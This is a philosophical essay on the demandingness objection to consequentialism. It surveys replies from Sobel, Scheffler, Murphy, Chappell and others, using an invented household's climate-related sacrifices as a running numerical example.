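Small demands can add up to a very large one. Tanyi describes someone deciding whether to spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that could use it to help save a child from a crippling illness. Giving one pound is easy, but the same reasoning applies to the next pound, and anyone who follows it every time will end up very poor.

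In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel gives the example of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back at least 13 times to lead others out, although a head injury had left her with seizures. She later worked as a spy and a nurse for the Union army, and she died nearly penniless. She could probably have made one more trip. If every act short of the best is wrong, she did wrong by not making it, which is an outrageous conclusion.

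Sobel lists thirteen replies that consequentialists can make. One is that people who give up all their friends and pleasures tend to burn out and do less good. This reply sometimes works. Suppose that losing the car made the household so miserable that it went back to beef and long flights. Giving up the car would then avert 400 units of harm and cause 550, so a maximizer would let the household keep it. Another reply is that blaming Tubman would put other people off doing good, so a consequentialist should only praise her. But on this reply she still acted wrongly, and other people only have a reason not to say so.

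Maximizing consequentialism can therefore demand a great deal, but it demands less of the household than of Tubman, because the household runs out of changes worth making, while there were always more people for Tubman to rescue.

Other moral theories can be very demanding too. Garrett Cullity points out in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) that the problem arises for anyone who accepts an ordinary duty to help people greatly when doing so requires almost no sacrifice, because there are so many such people and we can reach them so easily. York argues in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* that we should also consider what a theory would demand if the world were different, and that common-sense morality might then be extremely demanding. In a town where a child fell into the pond every few minutes, for example, the duty to rescue them would take up a person's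 whole life, but few people would conclude that there is no such duty.

### What makes a demand unreasonable

Tanyi distinguishes two things that critics might mean when they object to a demand. They might mean that morality doesn't really require the sacrifice. In that case, the second premise already amounts to the claim that consequentialism is mistaken, and a consequentialist will ask why. Or they might mean that the person lacks decisive reason to make the sacrifice. But then consequentialism could be right about what morality requires, even if it is sensible for Affluent to go to the theatre. To conclude that the theory is false, critics would have to add that morality never requires what people lack decisive reason to do. York thinks that only a version of the objection based on reasons can succeed, and that no theory is mistaken merely because it requires more than some fixed amount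 of sacrifice.

Most critics simply rely on a strong feeling that morality can't require so much. Shelly Kagan replies that this intuition can't support a philosophical position unless someone can give a good rationale for it.

Bernard Williams offered something like a rationale with the case of Jim, a botanist who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. According to utilitarianism, Jim should shoot. Williams objected that the theory makes people no less responsible for what they fail to prevent than for what they do. It also requires Jim to treat a commitment he has built his life around as one more item in a sum, which Williams called "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

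Tanyi points out that the integrity objection differs from the demandingness objection, since a theory could require very little of people and still disregard their commitments. Sobel adds that we sympathise with Williams only because we imagine harmless commitments. If someone's life's work involved injuring people, we wouldn't mind if morality required them to stop. So the integrity objection would help the shopper more if morality required her to leave her father and volunteer abroad. It helps her less with the car, because driving to see him does some harm.

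Kagan raises a similar problem for explanations based on how much a person must give up. Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests several times the weight of other people's. Kagan objected that this would let them cause harm for their own benefit, not just decline to prevent it. With a weight of five, for example, a person could inflict 400 units of harm on strangers to spare himself 100. Most people would call it monstrous to kill a rich uncle for his money on this reasoning, but the household reasons the same way when it keeps its car.

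### Explaining the intuition away

Some philosophers think the intuition is just self-interest. Sobel cites a version of this idea from John Harris, and suggests that stories about self-made heroes may have led even poorer people to feel that the well-off matter more. In *Defusing the demandingness objection*, Braddock (2013) argues more generally that the causes of these intuitions make them unreliable. Other critics attribute them to poor information or a failure to imagine what other people are going through.

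The psychology paper *What's in It for Me?* (2025) lends this some support. It reports that people are less interested in becoming more moral than in improving themselves in other ways, and attributes this to their beliefs about how moral improvement would affect their own well-being. But people can want to avoid a sacrifice without judging that nobody has to make it. They can also be wrong about how a change would affect them, as may have been the case for hospital patients who would have refused a vegetarian diet if asked but enjoyed the vegetarian tagine they were served.

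Self-interest can't fully explain why people resist demanding duties to help, because they accept demanding duties not to harm. Would-be heirs, for example, have a strong interest in believing that they may kill their rich uncles, but hardly any of them believe it.

### Joe, Sally and the kidney

Sobel's own argument doesn't depend on discrediting the intuition. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney, because she would lose more without it than he would by giving it up. People who press the demandingness objection say this is too much to ask.

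But a morality that lets Joe refuse also lets Sally die, and she might think that *it* asks too much of her. Sobel argues roughly as follows:

1. The objection counts what a theory requires Joe to give up, but not what it allows Sally to lose.
2. Sally would lose more than Joe, so the size of the loss can't be the reason for counting only his.
3. The objection must therefore assume that the costs a theory imposes matter more than the costs it lets people suffer.
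4. Consequentialists reject that assumption.
5. So the objection can persuade only people who have already rejected consequentialism on other grounds.

Sobel argues that anyone who treats the two kinds of burden differently needs a separate argument for doing so, and that the demandingness objection would rest entirely on that argument. He doesn't claim that Joe must give up the kidney, or that the two kinds of burden matter equally. The same applies to satisficing consequentialism, which seems less demanding than the maximizing kind only if we consider the donor and ignore the person who would have received the rest of the money.

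The same question applies to the household's car. The household loses 100 units if morality requires it to give up the car, and other people lose 400 if morality lets the household keep it. Someone who objects that the requirement is too much to ask still has to explain why we should worry more about the household's 100-unit loss.

### Replies to Sobel

Perhaps the trouble with consequentialism is how much a person must give up over a lifetime, rather than on any one occasion. Sobel agrees that, as the world is, people would have to give up far more to follow consequentialism than to follow its rivals. But this still leaves out what people lose when nobody helps them. The complaint that consequentialism never allows anyone a break from helping fails too, because people without enough to eat would still be hungry during the break.

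Liam Murphy thinks we shouldn't blame a theory for harm it merely permits, since the people who choose to do the harm are responsible. Sobel answers with a theory that is like common-sense morality except that anyone may do whatever they like to Joe. It doesn't require anyone to hurt Joe, but he would be right to find it very demanding.

Handing over a kidney does seem different from having someone take it, so maybe it matters that Joe has to make the sacrifice himself. But if only the sacrifices we must make ourselves counted as demands, a theory could become less demanding, without becoming any better, by requiring Joe's neighbours to take his kidney by force.

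In the best reply, Fiona Woollard suggests that morality should be something we can generally expect people to choose to follow. That would explain why the objection is about Joe, since he has the choice to make. Sobel answers that this works only if we take people's reasons to be selfish enough to excuse Joe, but not so selfish that nothing worth calling morality could fit them.

He also considers a case in which Sally could steal the kidney. Refraining would cost her her life, which is more than giving a kidney would cost Joe. If a high cost to the person choosing were enough to defeat a moral requirement, she would be permitted to steal it. To avoid this result, Woollard's defender must say that the reason not to take someone's kidney is much stronger than the reason to give up one's own. That brings back the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, which consequentialists reject.

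The demandingness objection can't stand alone, but it may still be useful to someone who already distinguishes between harming people and failing to help them. That person can say that the duty to help stops at a much smaller sacrifice than the duty not to harm. This would defend Affluent better than the shopper, because buying theatre tickets only leaves people without help, while driving adds to the damage.

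The shopper might do better to appeal to contractualism, a family of views on which moral principles must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. Some contractualists compare people's losses one at a time instead of adding them up. That favours Sally over Joe, since she would lose more than he would. But if the 400 units of harm from the car are spread over millions of people, the shopper may lose more by selling it than any one of them loses if she keeps it. Sobel notes that a sacrifice can help many people who each gain less than the giver loses. He replies that treating many small losses differently from one large loss would need its own justification.

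It is also doubtful that the harm from driving is spread so thinly. On the rough estimate based on John Nolt's figures, a lifetime of driving accounts for about a fifth of one death or serious injury. If that means a one-in-five chance that somebody dies or is seriously hurt, the driver may have a particular victim, like Sally, although nobody will ever be able to identify that person.

Sobel's argument doesn't rule out a more modest version of the objection. Even if demandingness isn't itself a flaw in consequentialism, the feeling that the theory requires too much may be good evidence of some other flaw, such as ignoring people's rights. Philosophers would still have to identify that flaw, and they can't assume that correcting it would excuse the shopper.

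### Whether difficulty counts as well as cost

Chappell gives another answer to Sobel in *Willpower Satisficing*. He thinks a demand calls on a person's will. Consequentialism requires Joe to do something very hard, while a morality that lets him refuse doesn't require Sally to do anything. This explains why "demanding" seems to describe Joe's situation but not hers. It doesn't explain why the difficulty of his choice should matter more than her death. For that, Chappell relies on an account of when people deserve blame, which he builds into a theory of permissible action.

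His answer also raises the question of what kind of demand the objection is about, which White asks in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015). Most philosophers have assumed it is about lost well-being. Others have suggested that a theory can be demanding because it interferes with a person's projects or leaves her with few options. McElwee adds psychological difficulty, and uses it to explain why people may favour themselves over others, their families over strangers, and even their short-term good over their long-term good. Lost well-being can't easily explain the last of these. Someone who stays on the sofa instead of going for a run may be worse off for it, yet we still find the run demanding.

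Chappell goes further and replaces cost with difficulty. He compares two cases. In one, you could save many lives by donating part of your savings, but you've never seriously considered anything like it. In the other, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking. You dreamed about it, so you are fairly used to the idea when you wake up and find that the payment is real. To save the lives, you only have to leave the payment in place.

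Chappell thinks that deciding to donate is more demanding than not cancelling a donation because it takes more willpower, even though you would lose the same money either way. If he is right, how demanding an act is can't depend only on how much well-being you lose.

But the cases differ in other ways. Cancelling the payment might seem like taking something away from the people it would save, which could be why it seems easier to require you to keep it. Chappell replies that acting and refraining differ only because we usually find it easier to leave things alone. He thinks that not cancelling would be just as demanding if you found it just as hard. A defender of the cost view could also say that the dreams have made you mind the loss less, so the two donations don't cost you the same.

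Shoppers face more ordinary versions of this choice. If a delivery service put lentils in a shopper's basket by default, she would only have to leave them there instead of deciding to give up mince. She would eat the same dinner either way, but keeping the default would take less willpower.

### When something is hard but costs little

Chappell's other main evidence comes from things that are good for us but hard to do. A vegetarian diet may leave a person better off overall, yet breaking the habit of eating meat can take a lot of willpower. Someone who thinks only losses of well-being matter could answer that the new vegetarian misses the taste of bacon now, even if she benefits later. So Chappell describes a lazy person who knows that he'll feel better as soon as he starts exercising. The only unpleasant part will be making himself begin, and that unpleasantness seems too slight to explain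 how burdensome the whole thing feels. Chappell specifies that he means the effort of getting to the gym, not the effort of lifting the weights.

Marcel van Ackeren defends the cost view in *How Morality Becomes Demanding* (2018). He accepts that difficulty can make morality more demanding, but only when it leads to further costs. The evenings a steak-eater spends fighting his craving count as a burden only if they have such effects, like leaving him tired or short-tempered with his children. Van Ackeren treats restrictions in a similar way. Losing options can be costly because it stops a person doing things that would benefit her, limits the interests she can develop later, or makes society less open.

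The dispute is about whether a duty can be burdensome when it is hard but requires no sacrifice. The example of the lazy exerciser suggests that it can, but a duty can feel burdensome without giving someone an excuse for not fulfilling it. Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, observes that people often blame someone less when an act is difficult, but that sometimes difficulty seems to make little or no difference. For example, a man who finds it very hard to pay his cleaner because he despises her gets no sympathy, whereas exhaustion or an old habit would be a better excuse.

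The opposite case is harder for Chappell. Adam has taken a pill that temporarily switches off his emotions, and must choose between saving five strangers and saving his best friend. He could easily choose the strangers, but he knows that the pill will wear off and that if his friend dies he will be devastated for the rest of his life. If only difficulty counts, saving the strangers isn't demanding at all. Chappell accepts this and thinks Adam must save them, assuming that doing so really leads to the better outcome.

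Many people will find that hard to believe. The car raises the same doubt, because even if the shopper could sell it without using any willpower, she would still lose hours on the bus every working day. A view that counts both how much a person gives up and how difficult it is to do so, as McElwee's does, handles these cases better. Chappell admits that such a view is possible, but points out that its defenders would have to explain how to weigh one against the other.

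### What difficulty is

Until recently, philosophers who appealed to difficulty said little about what it is. In *Difficulty*, forthcoming in *Mind*, Hendrickx (2025) proposes measuring it by how much of a person's capacity for deliberate mental control a task takes up. People use this capacity to work through a long sum or resist checking their phones, but not to recognise a friend's face, which happens automatically. If a task needs more control than a person has, it is impossible for her, not just difficult.

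The account explains why practice makes things easier. A child adding five and three has to count on her fingers, while an adult remembers the answer. A new vegetarian has to think about what to cook and whether the soup contains chicken stock, but after a few months she does most of this without thinking. Circumstances also affect how hard something is. Hendrickx notes that homework is harder while a phone is ringing, and choosing an unfamiliar dinner is presumably harder when shopping with a tired child.

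How difficult a task is for someone depends on the easiest way they could do it. Hendrickx imagines George, who tries to pick up a glass with his feet and complains that it is hard. It would be hard if he had no arms, but he does have arms and is just going about it the wrong way. Someone who says vegetarian cooking is too hard because nut roasts take all afternoon may be making the same mistake, if she could have made lentil soup.

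Hendrickx criticises Chappell for treating willpower as a store that runs down with use, an idea that large replication studies have failed to support. But Chappell says his argument doesn't depend on that theory, and Hendrickx agrees. As of 2026, cognitive scientists had not agreed on why mental effort feels unpleasant.

Hendrickx thinks his account strengthens Chappell's case, but it covers more kinds of effort than Chappell needs. Chappell is interested in the effort of making yourself do something. A keen solver of cryptic crosswords doesn't need that effort, even though the puzzles take a great deal of mental control. Likewise, tracing a chocolate bar's suppliers would be difficult for almost anyone, but it might hardly be a burden for someone who enjoyed the detective work.

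### Beef and the car

The household's burdens have so far combined cost and difficulty. Suppose they divide as follows. The division is invented, like the totals.

| Option | Lost well-being | Difficulty | Harm averted per unit of lost well-being | Harm averted per unit of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop eating beef | 2 | 8 | 150 | 37.5 |
| B: drop one long flight | 15 | 5 | 16.7 | 50 |
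| C: keep phones longer | 3 | 2 | 16.7 | 25 |
| D: give up a suburban car | 90 | 10 | 4.4 | 40 |
| E: trace every ingredient and supplier | 30 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

How sharply returns diminish depends partly on what we count as a burden. If only lost well-being counts, returns fall steeply after beef, and the return on giving up the car looks poor compared with every other option except tracing ingredients. If only difficulty counts, giving up the car is the second-best option, ahead of beef. Returns in that case fall by half, from 50 to 25, over the four best options and drop to almost nothing when the household starts tracing ingredients.

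A maximizing consequentialist counts difficulty only where it makes somebody worse off. Even if the difficulty made nobody worse off, she would still require A to D and reject E, because tracing would lower the household's well-being by 30 units and spare others a loss of only 20. The distinction between difficulty and lost well-being matters more to people who want to limit what morality can demand. If they limited only lost well-being, the household could not excuse eating beef by saying that stopping is hard, and if they limited only difficulty, it would have very little excuse for keeping the car.

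The two kinds of burden also change for different reasons. The burden of giving up beef is mostly difficulty, which a stronger will would reduce and which should shrink as lentils become a habit. The burden of giving up the car is mostly lost time. The bus takes two hours however determined the passenger is, so reducing that burden requires a faster bus.

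## Limits on total sacrifice

Anyone who thinks hours on the bus are too much to ask has to say how much morality can ask. One proposal limits how much good a person must do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a limit can still demand a great deal, because it ignores what people have to give up to do the good. For example, if the household had to avert two thirds of the 1,020 units of harm it can avert, the least burdensome way would be to give up beef and the car, a burden of 110 units. Other proposals take the burden into account, some more directly than others.

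### Counting your own interests for more

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give your own interests more weight than other people's. Call this weight M. You may do what you prefer unless some alternative would be better overall and

loss to others from your choice > M × your own loss from the alternative

Suppose M is 5. If the household keeps its car, others lose 400 units, which is less than 5 times the 100-unit burden of giving it up, so it may keep the car. It must give up beef (300 is more than 5 × 10), drop the flight (250 is more than 5 × 20) and keep its phones longer (50 is more than 5 × 5). It needn't trace its suppliers, because that wouldn't be better overall. Its total burden is 35 units, compared with 135 under maximizing consequentialism.

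Scheffler doesn't say how large M should be, and he admits that the precision of the formula is artificial. If M were 10, the household could keep replacing its phones as often as it liked. If M were below 4, it would have to give up the car. The household would also owe less if its choices had less than their average effect. If they had a fifth of that effect, an M of 5 would require it to give up only beef.

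The extra weight is optional, so the household may still sell the car, and doing so would be supererogatory. But Scheffler's rule does not seem to let people count their own interests for less than other people's. Tracing suppliers would burden the household by 80 units and spare others only 20, so a strict reading of the rule would make tracing them wrong. The encyclopedia suggests adding a separate permission to give up a greater good of your own for a lesser good to someone else.

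Scheffler defends the prerogative by arguing that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to how much those projects matter to the world, and that morality should reflect this. He rejects the simpler idea of exempting people from morality half the time, because during that half they could do anything, however cruel. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, replies that Scheffler never explains why morality should reflect this tendency by permitting people to act on it. People often fail to do what is best, but it doesn't follow that they are permitted to fail.

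M also needn't be constant. The encyclopedia suggests that you might have to put up with a headache if others gained more than five times what you lost, but could refuse to lose your legs unless they gained 20 or 30 times what you lost. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* likewise replaces Scheffler's fixed proportion. Such a rule would make keeping the car even easier to justify, because giving it up would be the household's largest sacrifice.

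### Whether the extra weight covers harm

The formula compares only the sizes of the losses, not who causes them, so it is open to Kagan's objection about harming others for gain. He argues that no value of M avoids this objection. Most people think they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, but any M large enough to let them keep the money would also let them kill a rich uncle to inherit the same sum.

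In a later essay, Scheffler replies that the two losses are not equal. A man who kills his uncle for the $10,000 would also face fear, shame and a good chance of prison, so he loses little by not killing him. A world in which people routinely killed for profit would also be far worse than one in which they didn't spend large sums on saving strangers.

These replies hardly help the shopper. Driving to work isn't punished, and most drivers feel no horror at it, so giving up the car really would leave her worse off. Driving does so much damage because it is a general practice, so the second reply even counts against her.

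Scheffler also describes a "no-harm" version of the prerogative, under which people may favour themselves only if they don't harm others in doing so, except where the harm leads to the best outcome. This protects the uncle, but if driving counts as harming people, it also removes the household's excuse for keeping the car. The household would then have to take options A to D, as under maximizing consequentialism. It could still decline to trace its suppliers, since tracing them would make the outcome worse.

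The encyclopedia considers a middle position, in which the agent's own losses count against duties not to harm, but those duties are stronger than duties to help. If they were twice as strong, an M of 5 for helping would become 2.5 for harming. The household would then have to give up the car, because doing so averts four units of harm for every unit of burden. To let the household keep the car, a defender of this view would have to argue that the stronger duty doesn't cover small, unintended contributions to climate change. That claim isn't absurd, but no choice of M can establish it.

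### Doing only your share

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, thinks that philosophers have misdiagnosed the trouble with utilitarianism. On his view, the complaint that it demands too much does little more than defend the way things are. The real fault is that it treats people who do their duty unfairly, by making them do more whenever others do less. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes his remedy, a "compliance condition" on principles of beneficence:

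sacrifice required when some people fail to comply ≤ sacrifice required if everyone complied

In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska test such views on a version of Singer's pond. Ten children are drowning and ten adults stand on the shore, each able to rescue all the children. If everyone does their share, each adult rescues one child. If nine of the adults walk away, Murphy's condition requires the tenth to rescue only one child, and she may then leave. Yet if a fallen tree had kept the other nine adults from the water, hardly anyone would think she was allowed to let nine children drown, and the children are in just as much danger either way.

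In a cheaper case from the encyclopedia, two people could save a life by paying $10 each, but one refuses. The other could still save the person by paying $20, but Murphy's condition seems to let her keep the money and allow the person to die. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) responds to his appeal to fairness by arguing that it may be unfair that she has to pay for someone else's failure, but it is also unfair that the person in need should suffer for it, and that person would suffer far more.

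Murphy could avoid these results by recalculating the shares whenever somebody leaves, but the last adult would then have to rescue all ten children, and the limit would disappear. He instead fixes each person's share at one moment. Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that any such moment is arbitrary. If one adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another arrives twenty seconds later, it is unclear when to count them.

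Other people's failures affect the household less than they affect a donor. When fewer people give, more need remains for each donor to meet, but the household's options stay the same when its neighbours go on eating beef. If everyone complied and nothing else changed, the household would still have to take options A to D, so Murphy's condition would not reduce what morality requires of it.

If everyone who ought to give up a car did so, living without one would probably become easier, because there would be more passengers and more buses. Suppose the burden fell from 100 units to 30, so that the household would bear 65 units in all under full compliance. As things are, giving up the car alone would impose 100 units, which is more than 65, so Murphy's condition allows the household to keep the car and take only A to C. This is a better excuse than just pointing out that the neighbours drive,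 because their driving is part of what makes the car so hard to give up.

The condition also applies to the shopper's campaign for a bus to her father's village, which would burden her by 150 units. If the 20 households that might give up their cars joined in, she and each household would bear about 7 units. She may therefore stop at 7 even if they refuse, although that much campaigning by one person would probably achieve nothing.

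But Murphy's principle is about beneficence. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that he regards helping as a duty of the whole group of people who could help, whereas each person separately has a duty not to harm anyone. If the shopper's driving harms people, she can't excuse it by saying that others aren't doing their share. The condition would then limit what she owes to the campaign, but not what she must give up to stop doing harm.

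### The hundredth small purchase

So far the household has had only five options, but a real shopper has thousands, most of them small. Suppose she finds 1,000 products, such as socks and soap, that she could replace with less harmful ones, and that each swap adds one unit of burden and averts ten units of harm. She has made 99 swaps and is considering the hundredth.

Sauchelli's *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness* (2025) describes Garrett Cullity's distinction between two ways of judging what she must do. On the iterative reading, she considers only the burden of the next swap, which is one unit for ten, so she must make it. She must also make the thousandth, by which time she bears 1,000 units. Scheffler's prerogative doesn't let her refuse, because with an M of 5 every swap still passes the test. The easy duty to help that Cullity discusses in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*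 thus becomes extremely demanding.

On the aggregative reading, she adds the hundredth unit of burden to the 99 she already bears and asks whether morality can require her to bear all 100. Comparing this total with the total harm averted doesn't help, because a hundred swaps avert 1,000 units and the ratio stays at ten to one however long she continues. Limiting her sacrifice on this reading requires either a fixed cap on her total burden or a rule that, as her burden grows, each further swap must avert more harm to be required.

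One argument for the iterative reading is that a consumer's first 99 swaps do not help whoever the hundredth would protect. Yet few people could live by this reading. According to the encyclopedia, many people think a rescuer may stop at some point, even if there are always more drowning children to save.

The encyclopedia also reports Cullity's argument for this. If it were wrong for you to spend money on your own pleasures, it would be just as wrong for the people you help to spend it on theirs. But you can't have a duty to help people do something wrong, so both you and they must be allowed some pleasures. For the shopper, part of the point of protecting a family from floods is that its members can go on living near each other and visiting. If their visits are worth protecting, it is hard to see how her own visits could be wrong.

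The philosopher Richard Arneson replies that this confuses what is good with what is right. Pleasure is good for the people who receive your money even if they ought to have passed the money on, and they gain more from it than you would because they are poorer. His reply seems correct. Visits to a parent can be worth protecting even if they don't justify unlimited harm to others, so the shopper still has to consider how her driving affects other people.

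According to the encyclopedia, someone who has wrongly passed up many chances to help may have a weaker claim to refuse the next one. This may be why some people who have worked mainly for their own benefit feel when they retire that they should give something back.

### The best rules for everyone to accept

Rule consequentialism judges acts by a set of rules, and judges the rules by their consequences. In Brad Hooker's version, as Sauchelli describes it, the right rules are those that would produce the most well-being if 90 percent of people accepted them. Accepting a rule means wanting to follow it and disapproving of people who don't. Hooker assumes these are ordinary people, who care most about themselves and those close to them. Getting them to accept a very demanding code might take so much effort that a less demanding one would do more good. Tim Mulgan asks which moral outlook it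 would be best to teach the next generation, and also counts the burden of teaching it.

If every household is like this one, a code that requires giving up the car as well as options A to C averts 400 more units of harm per household than a code that requires only A to C, and following it adds 100 units of burden. The stricter code is therefore better unless the extra burden of getting people to accept it exceeds 300 units per household. If widespread acceptance also brought better buses, and the burden of giving up the car fell to 30, that threshold would rise to 370. Leaving aside the burden of teaching either code, the stricter one would do more good with about 53 percent of households following it than the milder one would with 80 percent, if the rest did nothing in each case. So rule consequentialism may well require people to give up their cars.

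The code may also give the wrong answer where most people have not accepted its rules. A rule against driving might be excellent where everyone takes the bus, but harsh for a shopper who has no bus to take. In other cases the code may require too little, because it assumes that many people will share the work. Hooker therefore adds a duty to do more when this would prevent disaster. He limits this duty with Cullity's distinction: "The cost to the agents is to be assessed aggregatively, not iteratively."

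Sauchelli gives three reasons to doubt that Hooker and Mulgan have solved the problem of demandingness. The first applies mainly to Mulgan, who wants an outlook that we could justify to people in "broken futures", where climate change, for example, has made food and water scarce. Conspicuous consumption would be hard to justify to people who are short of water partly because of it. An outlook we could justify to them might therefore demand a lot from people living now.

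His second reason is that demanding views may be quite easy to teach. Novice Buddhists learn that no self lasts even from one day to the next, which may encourage them to be more impartial. Whole societies have learned to accept human sacrifice and witch-hunting, apparently without enormous effort. These examples show that people can come to believe almost anything. They are weaker evidence that people will accept large sacrifices of their own, since witch-hunting required very little sacrifice from the witch-hunters.

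The third reason is the most serious. Suppose it is permissible to spend 15 minutes counting blades of grass on your lawn instead of helping your neighbours. A rule consequentialist would have to explain this by the difficulty of teaching people to do otherwise, which seems irrelevant to whether it is permissible. A requirement can be hard to teach because it is too demanding, but also because people are prejudiced or because nobody has tried teaching it to children.

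Sauchelli considers fixing this by counting a difficulty only when it comes from human nature, meaning traits people typically have because of how the species evolved. The shopper's attachment to her father would then be relevant, and her neighbour's attachment to a sports car much less so. But aggression may be natural too, and a moral code shouldn't demand less of violent people because they find it hard to stop. Someone would still have to decide which natural traits count. Sauchelli concludes that if these theories turn out to demand a lot of the present generation, that isn't a serious fault, given what future people may have to bear.

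### Caps and cut-offs

Much of this reflects two simpler rules, a cut-off and a cap. A cut-off requires any option that prevents more than a certain amount of harm per unit of burden. For the household's separate options, Scheffler's prerogative works as a cut-off, with M as the minimum return. A cap limits the total burden a person must bear, whatever it achieves. Murphy's condition also sets a maximum burden, which depends on what full compliance would require.

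Diminishing returns determine where someone who follows a cut-off will stop. The household's returns fall from 10 for the phones to 4 for the car, so any cut-off of at least 4 but less than 10 requires exactly A, B and C. Someone who set the cut-off at 5 would give the household the same advice as someone who set it at 9. When returns stay level, as with the shopper's 1,000 swaps, a cut-off requires either all of the swaps or none.

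A cap doesn't depend on returns in this way. A limit of 100 units is the same whether those units avert 600 units of harm or 60. Returns matter only when the household decides what to do within the limit. The best set is A, B and C under any cap from 35 to 109, but beef and the car alone under a cap of 110.

Both rules can go wrong. A cut-off never lets the shopper stop making swaps, while a cap excuses her from even the easiest rescue once she has done enough. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who has reached her limit needn't pay $1 to save a drowning child. Lifetime caps are especially odd for consumers. If the household bore 35 units a year and its lifetime cap was 700, it could go back to eating beef after twenty years.

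The encyclopedia describes a compromise in which the cut-off rises as a person's past sacrifices add up. Suppose the cut-off starts at 5 and rises by 1 for every 10 units of burden the person has already borne. The table compares this rising cut-off with a fixed cut-off and a cap, treating each case separately.

| Case | Cut-off of 5 | Cap of 100 | Rising cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household's five options | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
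| 1,000 swaps, each with a burden of 1 and averting 10 | All 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| After 100 units of burden, a chance to avert 100 more for a burden of 1 | Required | Not required | Required |

The rising cut-off gives the most believable answers. It lets the shopper stop making small swaps, but she must still act when a very small sacrifice would do a lot of good. However, the starting figure and the rate of increase are arbitrary, and it isn't obvious which past sacrifices should count. If the shopper spent years caring for a sick parent and that counts, she may owe much less than a neighbour who buys the same things.

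Both the cap and the rising cut-off can also reward wasted effort. Suppose the household begins by tracing its suppliers, which takes 80 units of burden. Under the rising cut-off, any further option must now avert more than 13 units of harm per unit of burden. Giving up beef still passes easily, but giving up the flight, which averts 12.5, doesn't. Under the cap, the household has only 20 units of burden left, and it averts the most harm by using them to give up beef and keep its phones longer. Under either rule, it may keep taking the flight because it has already spent so much effort tracing suppliers.

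## Limits on effort, and the duty to be efficient

A rule that lets a household keep flying because it has exhausted itself tracing suppliers rewards wasted effort. Satisficing consequentialism, which permits any act whose outcome is good enough, has the same fault to a greater degree. Michael Slote proposed the view in 1984 to make consequentialism less demanding and closer to common sense.

Suppose that averting 600 units of harm a year is good enough. The household gives up beef, drops the long flight and keeps its phones longer, which averts exactly 600. Its electricity company then moves it to a cleaner supply at the same price, averting another 100. On Slote's view, the household may ask to switch back to the dirty supply, since 600 is still good enough. Ben Bradley made this objection in 2006. As Chappell explains it, the view lets people go out of their way to prevent something good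 when they could have left things alone.

Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, retells a more violent example from Tim Mulgan. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. A bystander can save all ten by pushing a heavy sandbag in front of it, or by shooting a man called Bob, whose body will fall on the track and stop the trolley. Saving ten people and killing one achieves about 90 percent of the possible good, so if 90 percent is enough, he may shoot Bob. A stricter standard would rule this out but make the theory nearly as demanding as one that requires maximizing the good.

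### An effort ceiling

Chappell thinks satisficers limit the wrong thing. If morality asks for less than the best because the best can be too hard, it should limit how much effort it demands, and people should do as much good as they can within that limit. He measures effort by willpower, not by lost well-being. He first proposed this in a blog post, *Satisficing by Effort* (2011): an act is permissible if and only if no alternative that takes up to X effort would do more good.

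That already forbids the phone call to the electricity company, because keeping the clean supply takes less effort and does more good. But it allows waste once your effort exceeds the ceiling. Slater borrows a case from Joe Horton in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, or you can let it crush your arms and save either one child or both. Losing both arms is more than morality can require, so neither rescue is compulsory, and the 2011 version lets you save one child and leave the other for no reason.

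The published theory, willpower-satisficing consequentialism, adds a rule against waste. An act is permissible if and only if

good done by the act ≥ good done by any alternative that takes up to W willpower,

where W is either X or the willpower the act itself takes, whichever is greater. You may still do nothing, but if you are willing to lose your arms, you must save both children.

Suppose that the household's burdens consist entirely of willpower and don't reduce its well-being, so that the good it does equals the harm it averts, and that X is 35. Options A to C (beef, the flight and the phones) take exactly 35 units of willpower and avert 600 units of harm, more than anything else the household could do with that effort. It must therefore do at least this much good. Giving up the car as well is supererogatory, because it would bring the total willpower required to 135 units, far above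 the ceiling.

Suppose the household takes A to C and then traces its suppliers. As with the earlier budget of 115 units, beef, the phones and the car would avert 750 units of harm instead of 620 for the same effort. So the household acts wrongly, although neighbours who stopped after A to C avert less harm and do nothing wrong. Weber calls such cases "supererogation holes", because the act is better than the required minimum but still impermissible.

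The verdict on the car depends on treating the whole burden of giving it up as willpower. If giving it up takes only 10 units of difficulty, and the other 90 are well-being lost by taking the bus, as in the division used earlier, then A to D take 25 units of difficulty altogether. The household would then have to give up the car under a ceiling of 35. A commenter on the 2011 post raised the opposite problem. If an act were slightly better for you and for everyone else than the alternative, but took slightly more effort than the ceiling, Chappell's view would still let you choose the alternative.

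### How much effort a decent person makes

Chappell bases the ceiling on a theory of blame. On this theory, people deserve blame when their acts show too little concern for others, and an act is permissible if a fully informed person with adequate concern might do it. For a consequentialist, concern consists of how much someone values other people's welfare and how much effort she will put into promoting it. X is the most willpower that a particular person must be willing to spend at a particular time to count as adequately concerned.

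Selfish people may therefore owe more effort. Chappell imagines being a selfish jerk who needs a great deal of willpower to treat others decently. When he later becomes kinder, decent behaviour takes a quarter of the effort, so his ceiling falls to a quarter of what it was. Suppose a man cares so little about others that changes A to C would take him 140 units of willpower instead of 35. If a decent person would make those changes, the extra effort doesn't excuse him from making them.

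Someone who struggles with a craving for steak may have a better excuse. Chappell thinks it generally doesn't matter whether the difficulty comes from mental illness, upbringing or a mistaken moral belief, unless the difficulty shows a lack of concern. But a person who finds it effortless to live without a car must give hers up if that does more good, however low the limit on the effort required of her.

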